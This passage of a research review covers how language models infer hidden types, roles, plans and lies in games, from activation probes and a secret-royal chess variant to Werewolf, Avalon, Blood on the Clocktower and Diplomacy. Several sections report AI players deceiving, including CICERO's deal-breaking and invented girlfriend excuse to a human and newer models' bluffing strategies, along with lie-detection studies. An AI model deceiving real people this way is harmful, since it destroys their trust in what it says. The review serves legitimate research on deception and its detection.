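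With one step, the probes for the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time. With two steps, their accuracy fell below 65%, and with three it stayed there or fell further, sometimes nearly to the 50% expected from guessing. The accuracy of stated beliefs also declined. A more complex probe became less accurate too, which makes it less likely that the simple probes were just missing information that was there.

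The evidence is also stronger in the paper's two-step example than in its one-step example. In the one-step example, a single A is 2.25 times as likely from one type as from the other. In the two-step example, an A in a red round is 16 times as likely, because one type plays A in 82% of those rounds and the other in 5%. If the other games are similar, the drop from one step to two must come from trouble combining the evidence.

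The three-step example is harder for any observer because the payoffs lead the two types to play A at similar rates, about 51% and 70% of the time. After 15 rounds, a perfect observer would identify the type about 78% of the time, compared with 92% in the one-step example. Weak evidence may therefore explain some of the models' low accuracy with three steps.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with two steps than with one, as expected of a player who uses the extra evidence. GPT-5.4 mini, which the researchers ran without written reasoning, did worse with two steps, as the open models did.

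### Early evidence, late evidence and drift

The researchers also trained probes to read individual past moves from Llama's activity in round 15. The probes learned to read the opponent's first and most recent moves fastest and the middle ones slowest. The researchers compare this to how people remember the start and end of a list best.

If an opponent's strategy never changes, a model should weight every move equally when estimating that strategy, regardless of when the move was played. But a move that is easier to read from the model's activity doesn't necessarily have more influence on its estimate. Researchers could test the effect of order directly by rearranging the same moves and checking whether the estimate changes.

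The evidence is clearer that the models drift away from Bayes' rule as a game goes on. In the one-step example, every A should multiply by 2.25 the odds of the type that plays A more often, whether in round 2 or round 20. The probe readings for Llama were close to this at first but later changed too little. For example, an A late in the game might multiply the odds by only 1.5.

The correlation between the actual and the correct changes fell by more than half by round 10 of the matrix games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. The correlation for stated beliefs started lower and also fell. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 drifted too, but more slowly.

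For poker, the researchers calculated the correct change from the probability that the opponent's model would make the same bet with each possible card. This standard is very demanding because a player at the table would have to estimate those probabilities. Some of the deviation could therefore come from misjudging the opponent's habits.

### From belief to action

A model could still play badly with an accurate estimate. To test whether the estimate affects play, the researchers altered the models' activity during games, shifting it in the direction that a probe associates with, for example, a higher card in the opponent's hand. They then checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it made when the opponent really had such a card. In matrix games, this happened in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For GPT-OSS-20B in poker, the result was close to chance.

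The information the probes read therefore affects the models' choices, but often only weakly. The researchers acknowledge that the models may instead rely on a richer representation that the probes only partly capture.

Writing the probe's reading into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but did not reliably raise their payoffs. One reason may be that the readings were often wrong. In hide-and-seek, GPT-5.4 played much better when given the opponent's true belief. Another reason may be that a better estimate can lead to the same choice, as in that game.

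The models also favoured the letter A. When A was the best reply to the belief the probe decoded, they often gave it a probability above 90%, but when B was the best reply, they gave B a much lower probability. The preference stayed with A when the researchers listed B first, so it wasn't a preference for the first option listed, as the first version of the study had described it. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced this bias but didn't raise payoffs overall.

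A model can also play well without identifying its opponent's type. In a version of the type experiment that always included the payoffs, Llama chose the best reply 94% of the time with three steps, and Qwen3 did so 86% of the time. Both did better than with one step, although the opponent's type was hardest to read in the three-step version. A player can ignore the type, count how often the opponent plays A, and choose the reply with the highest expected payoff.

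The revised study suggests that newer models have narrowed this gap, at least in simple games. In 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three, GPT-5.4 mini could have raised its expected payoff by acting on its stated belief. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) reports a similar "knowing–doing" gap in more realistic poker, where models' actions departed from their reasoning.

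### A royal piece that can change in secret

A player's plan can change during a game, unlike a hidden card, which stays the same for the whole hand. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, tested language models on a chess variant with a hidden choice that can also change. Each player's king starts as the royal piece, and capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. From the fourth turn, a player can secretly make any of their other pieces royal instead, and can change the royal piece again 15 moves later.

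On every turn, the model receives the board, the earlier moves and the identity of its own royal piece. It replies with a move and a list of the opponent's pieces that might be royal. It gives a probability for each listed piece and a single probability for all the others combined. The opponent is a simple chess program, and the software records which piece is really royal.

The main test used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost Google model, in 80 games. The model captured 62 pieces that it had rated at least 50% likely to be royal, and only one was royal (0 of 22 in the first batch of games and 1 of 40 in the second). Other models did better in much smaller samples. GPT-5 mini was right on 2 of 14 such captures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 4 of 8.

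The figure of 1 in 62 looks worse than random guessing, but captured pieces are not a random sample. The opposing program prefers to give royal status to pieces that are well defended and not under attack, so a piece that is easy to capture is usually not the royal one. In the 80 games, the royal piece was open to capture on only 62 of the model's turns (the number is a coincidence), according to a follow-up by Joshi (2026), *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*. The counts in the follow-up allow a comparison between confident captures and captures in general:

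| Model | All captures that took the royal piece | Captures at 50% confidence or more that did |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, original test | About 2% | 1 of 62 (2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rebuilt test | About 3% | 20 of 235 (9%) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, rebuilt test | About 8% | 122 of 202 (60%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rebuilt test | About 8% | 59 of 84 (70%) |

In the original test, the model's confident captures were right about as often as its captures in general, so its confidence barely predicted whether a capture was right. But the model didn't systematically avoid the right piece either.

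Joshi also checked for selection by scoring every piece the model listed on every turn once the royal piece could have changed, not only at captures. The model still did worse than an observer who gives every remaining piece the same probability. Its average squared error was higher by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second, compared with about 0.12 at captures. The overconfidence is therefore real, but looking only at captures exaggerates it. This check still covers only pieces the model listed, in replies that followed the required format.

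The model's captures also had little to do with its stated beliefs. In 91 captures for which it had listed at least two candidates, the piece it took was on the list only 24 times, about as often as expected by chance. It was probably capturing for ordinary chess reasons. In one game, it rated two pieces at 70% and 20%, captured a third that it had given no chance, and won because that piece was royal.

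A better observer might not have found the royal piece much more often. The program changes which piece is royal at nearly random times, and none of the predictors Joshi tested reliably beat equal probabilities once a change was possible. The model's mistake was to report high confidence with so little evidence from the game.

For the rebuilt test, Joshi asked for the move and the belief separately and had the models reason before answering. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite remained badly overconfident, so the new set-up alone can't explain the newer models' improvement. The newer models also belong to a more capable product line, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from their being newer.

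When the royal piece was open to capture, the two newer models listed it at least about 98% of the time, but gave it at least a 50% chance of being royal in only about a fifth of cases. In those 203 cases, they captured it 181 times. They still usually failed to identify the royal piece, but their high confidence had become a useful sign that they had identified it correctly.

All these games were against the same program, which always looks for a safe place for its royal piece. A person might give royal status to an exposed pawn because no opponent would expect it there.

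## Reading human players in Werewolf

In Joshi's chess games, the program's royal piece could stay secret without any discussion, but Werewolf players have to talk about the roles they are hiding. In a typical game, twelve players get secret roles. Four are wolves, who know one another, and four are ordinary villagers, who know only their own role. The other four side with the villagers and have special powers. The seer, for example, can check each night whether one player is a wolf, and the witch has one dose of poison and one antidote.

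Every night the wolves agree on someone to kill, and every day the survivors argue about who the wolves are and vote one player out. The villagers' side wins once all the wolves are gone, and the wolves win once either all the ordinary villagers or all the players with special powers are gone.

Wolves often claim to be the seer, so the other players have to decide which of two claimants is lying and what the liar hopes to achieve. The role cards provide the ground truth for who is lying, but not for the liar's plan.

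### Televised games with a host who explains them

*Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang et al., 2025) introduces WereBench, a dataset of games from the television programme *Panda Kill*. It covers more than 80 games, 48 human players and 100 hours of video, with 15 versions of the rules. Annotators matched every speech to its speaker, recorded the votes and the use of special powers, and marked the turning points. After each match, an expert host who knows all the roles explains the players' bluffs and reasoning.

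The host's account is valuable because most game records contain only what players did. But it is an outsider's interpretation, and a player may have intended something else.

In October 2025, Song and colleagues used these games for a fixed-history test called WereAlign. They made the questions about players' speeches as follows:

1. Annotators write five example questions for each of five skills.
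2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the examples and the public information available at a turning point. It writes new questions from the viewpoint of the winning side's most valuable player.
3. Annotators read what this player said and did next, and summarise it as the right answer.
4. Gemini writes eight wrong answers. Some would be right in a slightly different game, for example if two players had other roles or an important clue were missing. Others rest on poor reasoning, such as trusting a player for being friendly.
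5. Annotators check the wrong answers.

In two decision tasks, the models also choose whom to vote out and list the players on the opposing side. They work from text, so they can't use the faces and voices that the players could.

### From a speech to a plan

One published item shows how much players can hide in their speeches. On the second day, three wolves, four villagers and two players with special powers are still alive. Player 10 claims to be the seer and accuses Player 7 of being a wolf. Player 7 claims to be the guard, a special role on the villagers' side.

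In this version of the game, a wolf can leave by revealing their role, which ends the day. Player 7 argues that if the accusation were true, the wolves would already have won. One wolf would leave now, the pack would kill Player 11 that night, another wolf would leave the next day, and Player 7 would then secure the win. Since none of this has happened, Player 7 concludes that they must be innocent and that everyone should vote out Player 10.

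Player 7 is a wolf and is using the supposedly absurd scenario to instruct the other wolves, though the speech sounds like an ordinary defence. Player 4, a fellow wolf, should leave now, and the third wolf should make one kill that night and leave the next day. Player 7, who can kill two people a night once the other wolves are gone, could then make two more kills. That would give the wolves three kills when only two players with special powers are left, Players 10 and 11, and Player 7 has named both in the speech.

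The right answer is to indirectly tell Player 4 to leave and to mark Players 10 and 11 as targets. Wrong answers include attacking Player 6 over an old accusation and dwelling on the witch's use of poison.

However, the model must identify the strategy that best unifies "the pack's narrative", and that phrase reveals that Player 7 is a wolf. This is probably the hardest part to infer, because the speech sounds innocent to anyone who doesn't already suspect Player 7. A stricter test would put the model in the position of a villager who has just heard the speech, and include an honest defence among the possible explanations. In another published question, the model must identify "the greatest deception" behind a player's change of sides, so it doesn't have to decide whether the player is being deceptive.

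### What each task measures

The tasks differ in where their right answers come from:

| Task | What the model has to work out | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Role inference | A player's role | The role cards |
| Opponent roles | Who is on the other side | The role cards |
| Deception reasoning | What is false or contradictory in a player's story | The facts of the game |
| Persuasive statements | Why a player said something | The motive that best fits the situation |
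| Strategic judgment | What a player should do now | What the best player did next |
| Counterfactual trade-off | What an action would lead to | What happened next |
| Voting | Whom to vote out | The best player's vote |

Role inference and opponent roles are scored against a firm ground truth, but they test whether a model can infer a player's role, not the player's plan. Strategic judgment and voting measure whether the model agrees with a good player. Counterfactual trade-off measures whether it can predict how the game continues, which depends partly on what the other players do.

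The persuasive-statements task comes closest to testing whether a model can infer a hidden plan, because the model has to say what a speaker was trying to achieve. In one item, a villager publicly suggests that the wolves kill Player 12, who would otherwise steal the show. The possible answers include protecting Player 12 by reverse psychology, which DeepSeek-V3.2 chose, and making a joke. A joke is at least as likely on an entertainment programme, and only the villager knows for certain. Because the right answer is the motive that best fits the situation, a plausible explanation counts as correct even if the player never thought of it.

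### Scores by skill

Song and colleagues tested fifteen models, all now at least a year old. The table shows scores for six of them, in per cent. "Motive" stands for persuasive statements, "Strategy" for strategic judgment and "Outcome" for counterfactual trade-off.

| Model | Role | Deception | Motive | Strategy | Outcome | Vote | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 70 | 88 | 77 | 64 | 73 | 56 |
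| DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 54 | 78 | 68 | 56 | 64 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 52 | 53 | 80 | 66 | 52 | 62 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 48 | 50 | 79 | 69 | 52 | 78 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini | 42 | 43 | 60 | 53 | 46 | 55 | 58 |
| GPT-5-nano | 28 | 23 | 35 | 38 | 34 | 36 | 50 |

The speech questions have nine options, so guessing would score 11%. GPT-5-nano averaged 32%, nearly three times that, although Song and colleagues describe it as close to random. Eight of the fifteen models averaged below 50%.

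Song and colleagues emphasise the models' trouble with deception and counterfactual trade-offs, but the models struggled just as much with role inference. It was the lowest of the five speech scores for ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The strongest models did best on motives, where the ground truth is weakest. Their scores there may reflect an understanding of why people say things or an ability to recognise explanations that sound right.

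Song and colleagues give no chance level for the decision tasks. A random vote for one of the other players would match the best player's vote 9% of the time with twelve players alive and 20% with six. For the task of identifying opponents' roles, the chance level depends on how the scoring treats partly correct lists. A villager who picks four of the other eleven players at random will get 36% of the names right on average, but will name all four wolves only about once in 330 attempts. If the score is the share of correct names, GPT-5 did much better than chance, and GPT-OSS-20B, at 26%, did worse.

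GPT-5-nano was better than DeepSeek-R1 at naming opponents, even though it had the lowest average on the speech questions and DeepSeek-R1 had the second highest. The opponent score may therefore depend on something besides inference, such as how many names a model lists.

To find out why models fail, Song and colleagues added a short reminder of the relevant rule to each question. This raised GPT-5-nano's speech average from 31.7% to 33.5% and barely changed the strongest models' scores, so forgotten rules explain few of the mistakes. They also replaced the players' speeches with neutral summaries, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average on the two decision tasks from 49.6% to 52.9% but lowered its speech average from 57.6% to 54.9%. They suspect that persuasive wording leads models to vote badly. The same wording probably contains clues to the speaker's motives, which would explain why removing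 it made the speech questions harder.

### Problems with the right answers

Winning doesn't prove that every choice the best player made was correct. A player may take a foolish risk and get lucky, and two experts may prefer different moves in the same position. Song and colleagues didn't report how well other experienced players do on the questions, so a score of 72% could be far below human skill or about as high as anyone but the original player could expect to score.

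The best player may also have information that the model lacks. A seer who learned during the night that Player 4 is a werewolf has good reason to vote against Player 4, but the model is given only public information. If the seer hasn't announced the result, the model can match the vote only by luck or by finding other evidence.

A vote can also be a bluff, as when a wolf votes against another wolf to look innocent. Song and colleagues criticise earlier tests for comparing votes with true roles, since a deliberately misleading vote would then count as a mistake. Their own test avoids this by comparing a model's vote with the best player's, but a model that correctly identifies a wolf and votes against it then scores nothing if the best player voted against someone else. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had the highest voting score, 78%, but that doesn't mean it knew why the best players voted as they did.

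Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and the wrong answers, then came first in all five speech skills, averaging 72% compared with 61% for the next best model. On the decision tasks, where the answers come directly from the game record, it was second at voting and fifth at naming opponents. We would expect this pattern if Gemini could more easily reject wrong answers it had written itself. Alternatively, it may just be better at multiple-choice questions. Song and colleagues could check by having another model write a second set.

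At least one published example also contains an error. The question asks about Player 12's role, but the answers and the model's reasoning are about someone else's claim to be the witch. This may be a copying mistake in the paper, but it is still a reason to check the questions before relying on small differences between models.

### Checking human statements against the record

*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a firmer standard for human players' lies. It labelled 2,360 statements from videos of One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a version of the game with a single night, as true, false or neutral according to what the speaker knew at the time. A wolf's claim to be the seer is false, while a guess or a question is neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the labels using the players' roles and a hand-made record of what happened at night. In a check on part of the data,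 people agreed with 96.6% of its labels.

Twelve models received the conversation, along with images and sound if they could use them. They did well at recognising neutral statements but badly at judging factual claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 26% of the true or false statements by beginners and 29% of those by experienced players. GPT-5-mini correctly judged 10% and 12%. Choosing at random among true, false and neutral would give 33%, so the models probably labelled many factual claims neutral. Llama 3 8B scored highest on beginners' claims, at 69%, but identified none of the lies among them.

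Beginners lied in 19% of their statements about their own roles, and experienced players lied in 52%. An observer should therefore be much more suspicious of an experienced player's claim than of the same claim from a beginner.

This test has better ground truth than WereAlign's questions about motives, but it requires less inference. A model could recognise a false claim to be the seer without knowing whether the speaker wanted to protect a teammate, provoke the real seer or, as a villager, draw the wolves' attack.

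### Inferring intentions when models play one another

Researchers can ask a model player to choose an intention before it speaks, which they can't easily do in a televised game between people. In *INTERINTENT* (Liu, Anand and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played Avalon, a game in which a hidden minority tries to sabotage the group's missions. Before speaking, each player picked two or three intentions from a list, such as raising doubts about someone who had been on a failed mission. The models and three students then tried to identify these intentions from the speeches.

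The F1 score is high only when a guesser finds most of the true intentions and adds few wrong ones. A perfect score is 100. GPT-3.5 scored 25 to 32, GPT-4 46 to 47, and the students 61 to 65. Both models are long out of date, but the gap between them and the students was large at the time.

A perfect score was impossible because the players often didn't carry out the intentions they had chosen. Annotators judged that only 48% of GPT-3.5's responses and 65% of GPT-4's followed the chosen intentions well. In a separate task, the students could also read the players' private reasoning, and their scores rose to 75 and 83, so much of what a player intended was missing from the speech.

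*Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses "intention" in a much narrower sense. In its game, Undercover-V, five players get the same secret word, such as "banana", and a sixth gets a related one, such as "apple". Players take turns describing their word, then vote on who has the odd one. The game resembles The Chameleon, except that the odd player has a different word instead of none, and nobody may lie.

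Four models, including GPT-4o, played in three versions. The first version described its word and voted without explicitly inferring roles. The second began by guessing who was the odd player, called the spy. The third also used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical arguments, to test whether descriptions fitted a word. As spies, the three versions won 9.6%, 13.8% and 17.1% of their games, or 23, 33 and 41 out of 240. Inferring roles probably helped, but the eight extra wins with the theorem prover could easily be luck. If everyone voted at random and there were no ties, the spy would win a third of the time, so the other players were getting some information from the descriptions.

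The only "intention" to infer is whether a player is the spy, and at first the spy doesn't know their own role. Quan and colleagues also score how closely a player's descriptions match the majority's word and the other players' descriptions. These scores measure how well the player blends in, which helps a spy, but they don't show whether the player correctly inferred anyone's role.

### Newer models and Blood on the Clocktower

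Current models can carry out much more elaborate plans among themselves. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports on 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Werewolf in which the good team has to find and execute a hidden Demon while its evil teammates try to protect it. In each game, copies of one model played as the good team and copies of another as the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, came first. Its rating implies that it would beat Claude Opus 4.6, from February, in about 92% of games.

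In one game, Astra's Demon pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. An evil teammate privately suggested that the Demon accuse it, since the teammate's power would still work after death. The good players, copies of Claude Opus 5.5, executed the teammate. One of the good players then used a real power to confirm that the teammate had been evil, which made the Demon look honest. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

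In another game, Opus 5.5 played for evil against Opus 4.6. One good player was the Saint, whose execution would make the good team lose immediately. The good players had found the Demon, but an evil player knew she would become the new Demon if the old one died. She joined the accusers and proposed that they execute the Saint next if the game continued after the Demon's execution. The Saint agreed, expecting that execution to end the game.

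To see through either plan, the good players would have had to consider why an accuser might want an accusation to succeed. The games are therefore good for testing inference, but Patel's ranking is based on wins, so it doesn't separate inference from lying and coordination.

These games also don't show how well the models would read human players. Every player on a team is a copy of the same model, so it can predict its teammates partly from how it would act itself. The opponents are also models, and they may speak and reason differently from people. A human player may joke, forget a rule or hold a grudge from the previous game.

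Models' speech can also reveal their roles. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, studied 150 Chinese-language Werewolf games between models. The wolves used more words expressing certainty, and more expressing uncertainty, than the villagers did. Five language models tried to judge from a single speech whether the speaker was a wolf or a villager, after seeing two labelled examples from each side by the same speaker model. They were right 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study had no human players, so it can't show whether people reveal their roles in the same way.

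In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) had one person play with seven models in each game. When the person was one of the two wolves, the wolves won 8 of 10 games, compared with 9 of 20 in a comparable set of games between models. The models may have found the human wolf harder to read, but ten games are too few to tell. The other wolf was a model, and it may have done much of the deceiving.

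## Plans and promises in Diplomacy

The role cards in Werewolf show whether a player's claim is false, but not what the player meant to do next. Players of the board game Diplomacy tell each other their plans and then have to write down their moves, so researchers can compare the two.

In Diplomacy, each of the seven players runs a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 of them wins. Every turn starts with private conversations between pairs of players. All players then write an order for each of their armies and fleets, and reveal the orders simultaneously. A unit can use its turn to support another player's unit. Much of the bargaining is about such support, and no promise is binding.

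In gunboat, a silent version of the game, moves are the only evidence of a player's plans, and they can be misleading. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Zijlstra recalls playing Austria against Meta's program Diplodocus, which played Italy. Early on, Diplodocus entered one of Austria's home centres, which gunboat players would often take as an act of war. But the program repeatedly used strategies that experienced players avoid, so an opponent who relied on the usual conventions could easily have misjudged its plans.

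### One broken promise, several explanations

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) discusses a promise Germany makes to England. England has a fleet in Norway, and Germany has one in the neighbouring sea, the Skagerrak. England suggests that Germany move into Sweden and offers to support the move. Germany agrees, but when the players reveal their orders, Germany has sent its fleet elsewhere.

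If the fleet has attacked Norway, Germany may have been lying when it agreed to go to Sweden, or it may have changed its plan after hearing something alarming about England from Russia. If the fleet has gone to Denmark, Germany probably had to defend itself against France, but it may instead have lied to trick England into wasting a turn on support.

Suppose England thinks there is a 10% chance that the promise is a lie. With some invented numbers for how liars and sincere players behave, Bayes' rule gives the following:

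| Germany's order | Chance if lying | Chance if sincere | Chance of a lie, given the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 20% | 90% | 2% |
| Norway | 70% | 2% | 80% |
| Denmark | 10% | 8% | 12% |

The move to Denmark breaks the promise just as clearly as the attack on Norway, yet it barely changes the chance that Germany lied. (Liars sometimes go to Sweden because they can change their plans too.)

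Wongkamjan and colleagues count the unannounced move to Denmark as deception because it leaves England with a false belief that may affect its own orders. This is a reasonable way to measure how the broken promise affects England, but it doesn't show what Germany intended when it agreed. Asking Germany afterwards may not help, since a claim to have mistyped the order could be a lie.

In their own games, the researchers had players enter their planned orders before the conversations began. If Germany entered an attack on Norway, then promised to move to Sweden, and finally attacked Norway, the promise was most likely a lie. But if Germany first entered a move to Sweden, we still can't tell whether it changed its mind before or after making the promise.

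### Players who label their own lies

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, solved this problem by having players label messages over twelve complete games. Senders marked their messages as truthful or deceptive, and recipients marked whether they believed them. The dataset contains 17,289 messages, of which Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, count 842 as lies, or about 5%.

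These labels are unusually good ground truth because they come from the only person who knows whether the message is sincere. They also don't depend on what happens later. If Germany promised to move to Sweden and meant it, but then had to defend Denmark, the message is still labeled "truthful" even though Germany broke the promise. The television host who explains the Werewolf games, by contrast, has to infer the players' intentions.

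But the labels don't reveal the real plan behind a lie, and players may disagree about whether deceiving someone without saying anything untrue counts as lying. Only 286 of the 842 lies were mainly about moves. The others included false excuses and pretended loyalty, which researchers can't check against an order. In one example from *PU-Lie* (2025), a later study of the same data, Italy assured another player that all its messages had been true, and marked that message as a lie.

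Because lies are rare, a detector that labeled every message truthful would be right 95% of the time but find no lies. Precision and recall are more useful scores. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are lies, and recall is the share of lies that the detector flags.

Peskov and colleagues reported that their best model spotted lies nearly as well as the human recipients did. It used the conversation so far and the balance of power between the two players. When the 2025 study compared detectors on 1,000 of the messages, a version of this model had 26% precision and 17% recall.

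Humans set a low baseline for detecting lies. In the 2024 games, which used the same kind of labels, human players sent each other 45 lies. Recipients suspected 162 of the 2,276 messages they got from other people, and only five of those 162 were lies, a precision of 3% and a recall of 11%. Someone who picked 162 messages at random would have caught about three lies. Turns lasted ten minutes, so players had little time to think about each message.

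### How CICERO connected messages with moves

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta, 2022) introduced CICERO, the first program to play the full game at a human level. CICERO could only play Diplomacy, and its language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, was tiny by current standards. But its design is still interesting because it had separate parts for inferring plans, choosing moves and writing messages.

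The researchers had almost 13 million messages from 40,408 online games, but no record of the plan behind each message. They could have used the orders that the players eventually gave. These would be wrong, however, whenever a player had lied or had changed plans after sending the message. So they inferred the plans as follows:

1. An automatic lie detector selects situations in which a player does not seem to have lied about their orders.
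2. An "intent model" learns from these situations to predict two players' orders from the board and their conversation.
3. For each message in the full collection, the intent model sees the conversation only up to that point, followed by an invented message of agreement. The orders it predicts become the message's "intent".
4. A dialogue model learns to write the human player's message when given the board, the conversation and the intent.

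In one example, France says that its army in Belgium is moving to Holland, and England replies that it will support the move. The intent is then for France's army to move to Holland with the support of England's fleet in the North Sea. During a game, CICERO's planner chose the intended moves, and its dialogue model wrote a message to match.

On a small test set, the inferred intents matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method. These figures measure accuracy about what a message proposes, which may differ from what the sender privately intends. If Germany falsely promises to go to Sweden, the correct intent for that message is still a move to Sweden.

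To choose its own moves, CICERO also had to predict what people would really do. It combined an imitation of human play with an estimate of each player's interests:

P(action) ∝ P(action | imitation) × exp(value / λ)

The imitation model learned from human games which orders people tend to give in a particular position after a particular conversation. The second factor favours orders that benefit the player. This is the noisy-choice model with human habits as the starting point and 1/λ in place of the rationality parameter β.

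Suppose that after Germany's promise, the imitation model predicts an 80% chance that Germany moves to Sweden and a 20% chance that it attacks Norway, but attacking Norway is worth 2 points more to Germany. The predicted chance of an attack is then 23% if λ is 10 and 65% if λ is 1. A promise therefore raised the predicted chance of the promised move, but by less when the player had much to gain by breaking it. The value of an order depends on everyone else's orders, so CICERO repeated the calculation many times, adjusting all the players' predicted moves together.

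CICERO used messages to predict what other players would do, without explicitly judging whether a message was a lie. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which CICERO, playing France, offers England a truce and gets one of three replies. When England agrees to leave the English Channel if France also pulls back its fleet, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat and starts moving its armies away from the coast. When England answers that it can't trust France, CICERO puts the chance of an attack at about 90% and attacks first. When England agrees on the condition that France empties Kiel and Holland, CICERO pulls back its fleet but keeps its armies where they are, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

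As in the gem puzzles, the inference depends on both the words and the likely benefits of each move. In Diplomacy, the program must also account for what each player has heard. If CICERO has arranged an attack with an ally, it must predict the victim's moves as if the victim doesn't know about the attack.

### Winning without reading people well

Between August and October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who were not told that it was a program. It averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game and won a tournament with 21 participants.

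These scores don't show how much CICERO gained from its inferences about people, because it also had a very strong planner. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure the value of its messages in 180 games, each played by seven copies of CICERO, three of which could send messages. The best kind of real communication gained about 0.2 supply centres more than sending random messages from old games, and the difference could have been luck. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8 supply centres. However, copies of the same program may predict one another without talking, so messages could matter more in games with people.

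The researchers also ran 24 games in which people filled 69 seats and CICERO filled the rest. CICERO won 20 of the games but was much weaker at persuasion. A suggestion counted as successful if the recipient's final orders included the suggested move but the orders they entered before the conversation did not.

| Who made the suggestion | Who received it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% |
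| Person | CICERO | 8.6% |
| CICERO | Person | 10.9% |
| CICERO | CICERO | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as CICERO at persuading other people. A player who understands another player's plans should find it easier to suggest a move that player will accept, so this is some evidence that CICERO's advantage came from its own planning. But the participants knew that some of their opponents were programs and usually worked out which ones, so they may have trusted CICERO less. A more direct test of inference would be how often CICERO correctly predicted people's orders, which wins and persuasion rates don't measure.

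Researchers also dispute whether CICERO itself was honest. Bakhtin and colleagues describe its messages as largely honest, but *AI Deception* (2023) objects that the game logs contain premeditated deception. In one game, CICERO agreed with England on a demilitarised zone and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.

This could be the Norway problem again, with CICERO in Germany's place. CICERO recalculated its plan each time it sent or received a message, so its agreement may have matched its plan at that moment. The plans it stored when it sent each message could help show whether it did. This explanation doesn't work for every example. When a player asked where CICERO had been, it gave an excuse involving a girlfriend, which couldn't have matched a plan because its plans covered only moves on the board.

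In the 2024 games, an automatic check found broken commitments in 0.76% of CICERO's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. These figures are rough, since only about half of the messages it flagged contained a broken commitment. People nevertheless suspected 14.4% of CICERO's messages and only 7.1% of those from other people. By their own labels, people also lied in about 5% of their messages to CICERO, compared with 2% of their messages to other people.

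### Offers that are too good to be true

The 2025 study by Wongkamjan and colleagues used CICERO's estimates of what each position is worth to look for deceptive offers. Their system, CTRL-D, first extracts the proposed moves from a message. It then compares what would happen if the recipient accepted or refused, and if the sender kept or broke the promise:

- bait = recipient's value (accept, kept) − recipient's value (refuse, kept)
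- switch = recipient's value (accept, kept) − recipient's value (accept, broken)
- edge = sender's value (accept, broken) − sender's value (refuse, broken)

The bait is what the recipient would gain if the offer were honest, and the switch is what the recipient would lose if the sender betrayed them. The edge is how much more the sender gains from a betrayal when the recipient trusts the offer.

In an invented example, Germany asks England to support its fleet into Sweden. If England accepts and Germany keeps its word, England's position is worth 20 points. If England refuses and Germany goes to Sweden anyway, England's position is worth 16, so the bait is 20 − 16 = 4. If England accepts and Germany attacks Norway instead, England's position is worth 10, so the switch is 20 − 10 = 10. Germany's position after the attack is worth 25 if England accepted and 18 if it refused, so the edge is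 25 − 18 = 7. Germany therefore has a motive to deceive, and England has a lot to lose.

But many honest offers look like this too, because cooperation usually means giving the other player a chance to do harm. CTRL-D therefore passes the three values, along with a numerical summary of the message's wording, to a small neural network trained on labelled messages. The researchers tested it on 1,000 other messages from the 2020 dataset, 80 of which were lies:

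| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| CTRL-D with hand-corrected proposals | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| Model from the 2020 study | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked to compare orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | 9.5% | 55.1% |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. Its one false alarm was a message in which Germany promised Russia not to interfere with a move. CTRL-D correctly estimated that Germany could gain by breaking the promise, but Germany kept it. CTRL-D missed 61 lies, and 41 of those contained no proposal that it could extract, so a detector that relies on extracting proposals can't find most of the lies in the game.

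Llama 3.1 8B did little better than guessing when asked directly. It flagged almost half of all the messages, and even random flagging would have had a precision of 8%. It often treated a message as a lie because the orders in it differed from the ones CICERO predicted, although a player usually has several sensible options. The comparison with CTRL-D isn't quite fair, since CTRL-D had trained on labelled examples and Llama was only prompted. Llama 3.1 8B is also a small model from 2024, so its score is very weak evidence about current models.

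CTRL-D's high precision also calls for some caution. The main comparison doesn't include a version of the network without the three values, so it is hard to say how much the counterfactual reasoning contributed and how much the wording did. The training and test messages also seem to have come from the same twelve games, so the network could have learned the habits of particular players.

In a second test, on games between people and CICERO, precision fell to 73%. This test had no labels from the players, so reviewers compared the promises with the final orders instead. By that method, they could have counted Germany's forced defence of Denmark as deception.

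### Newer models at the board

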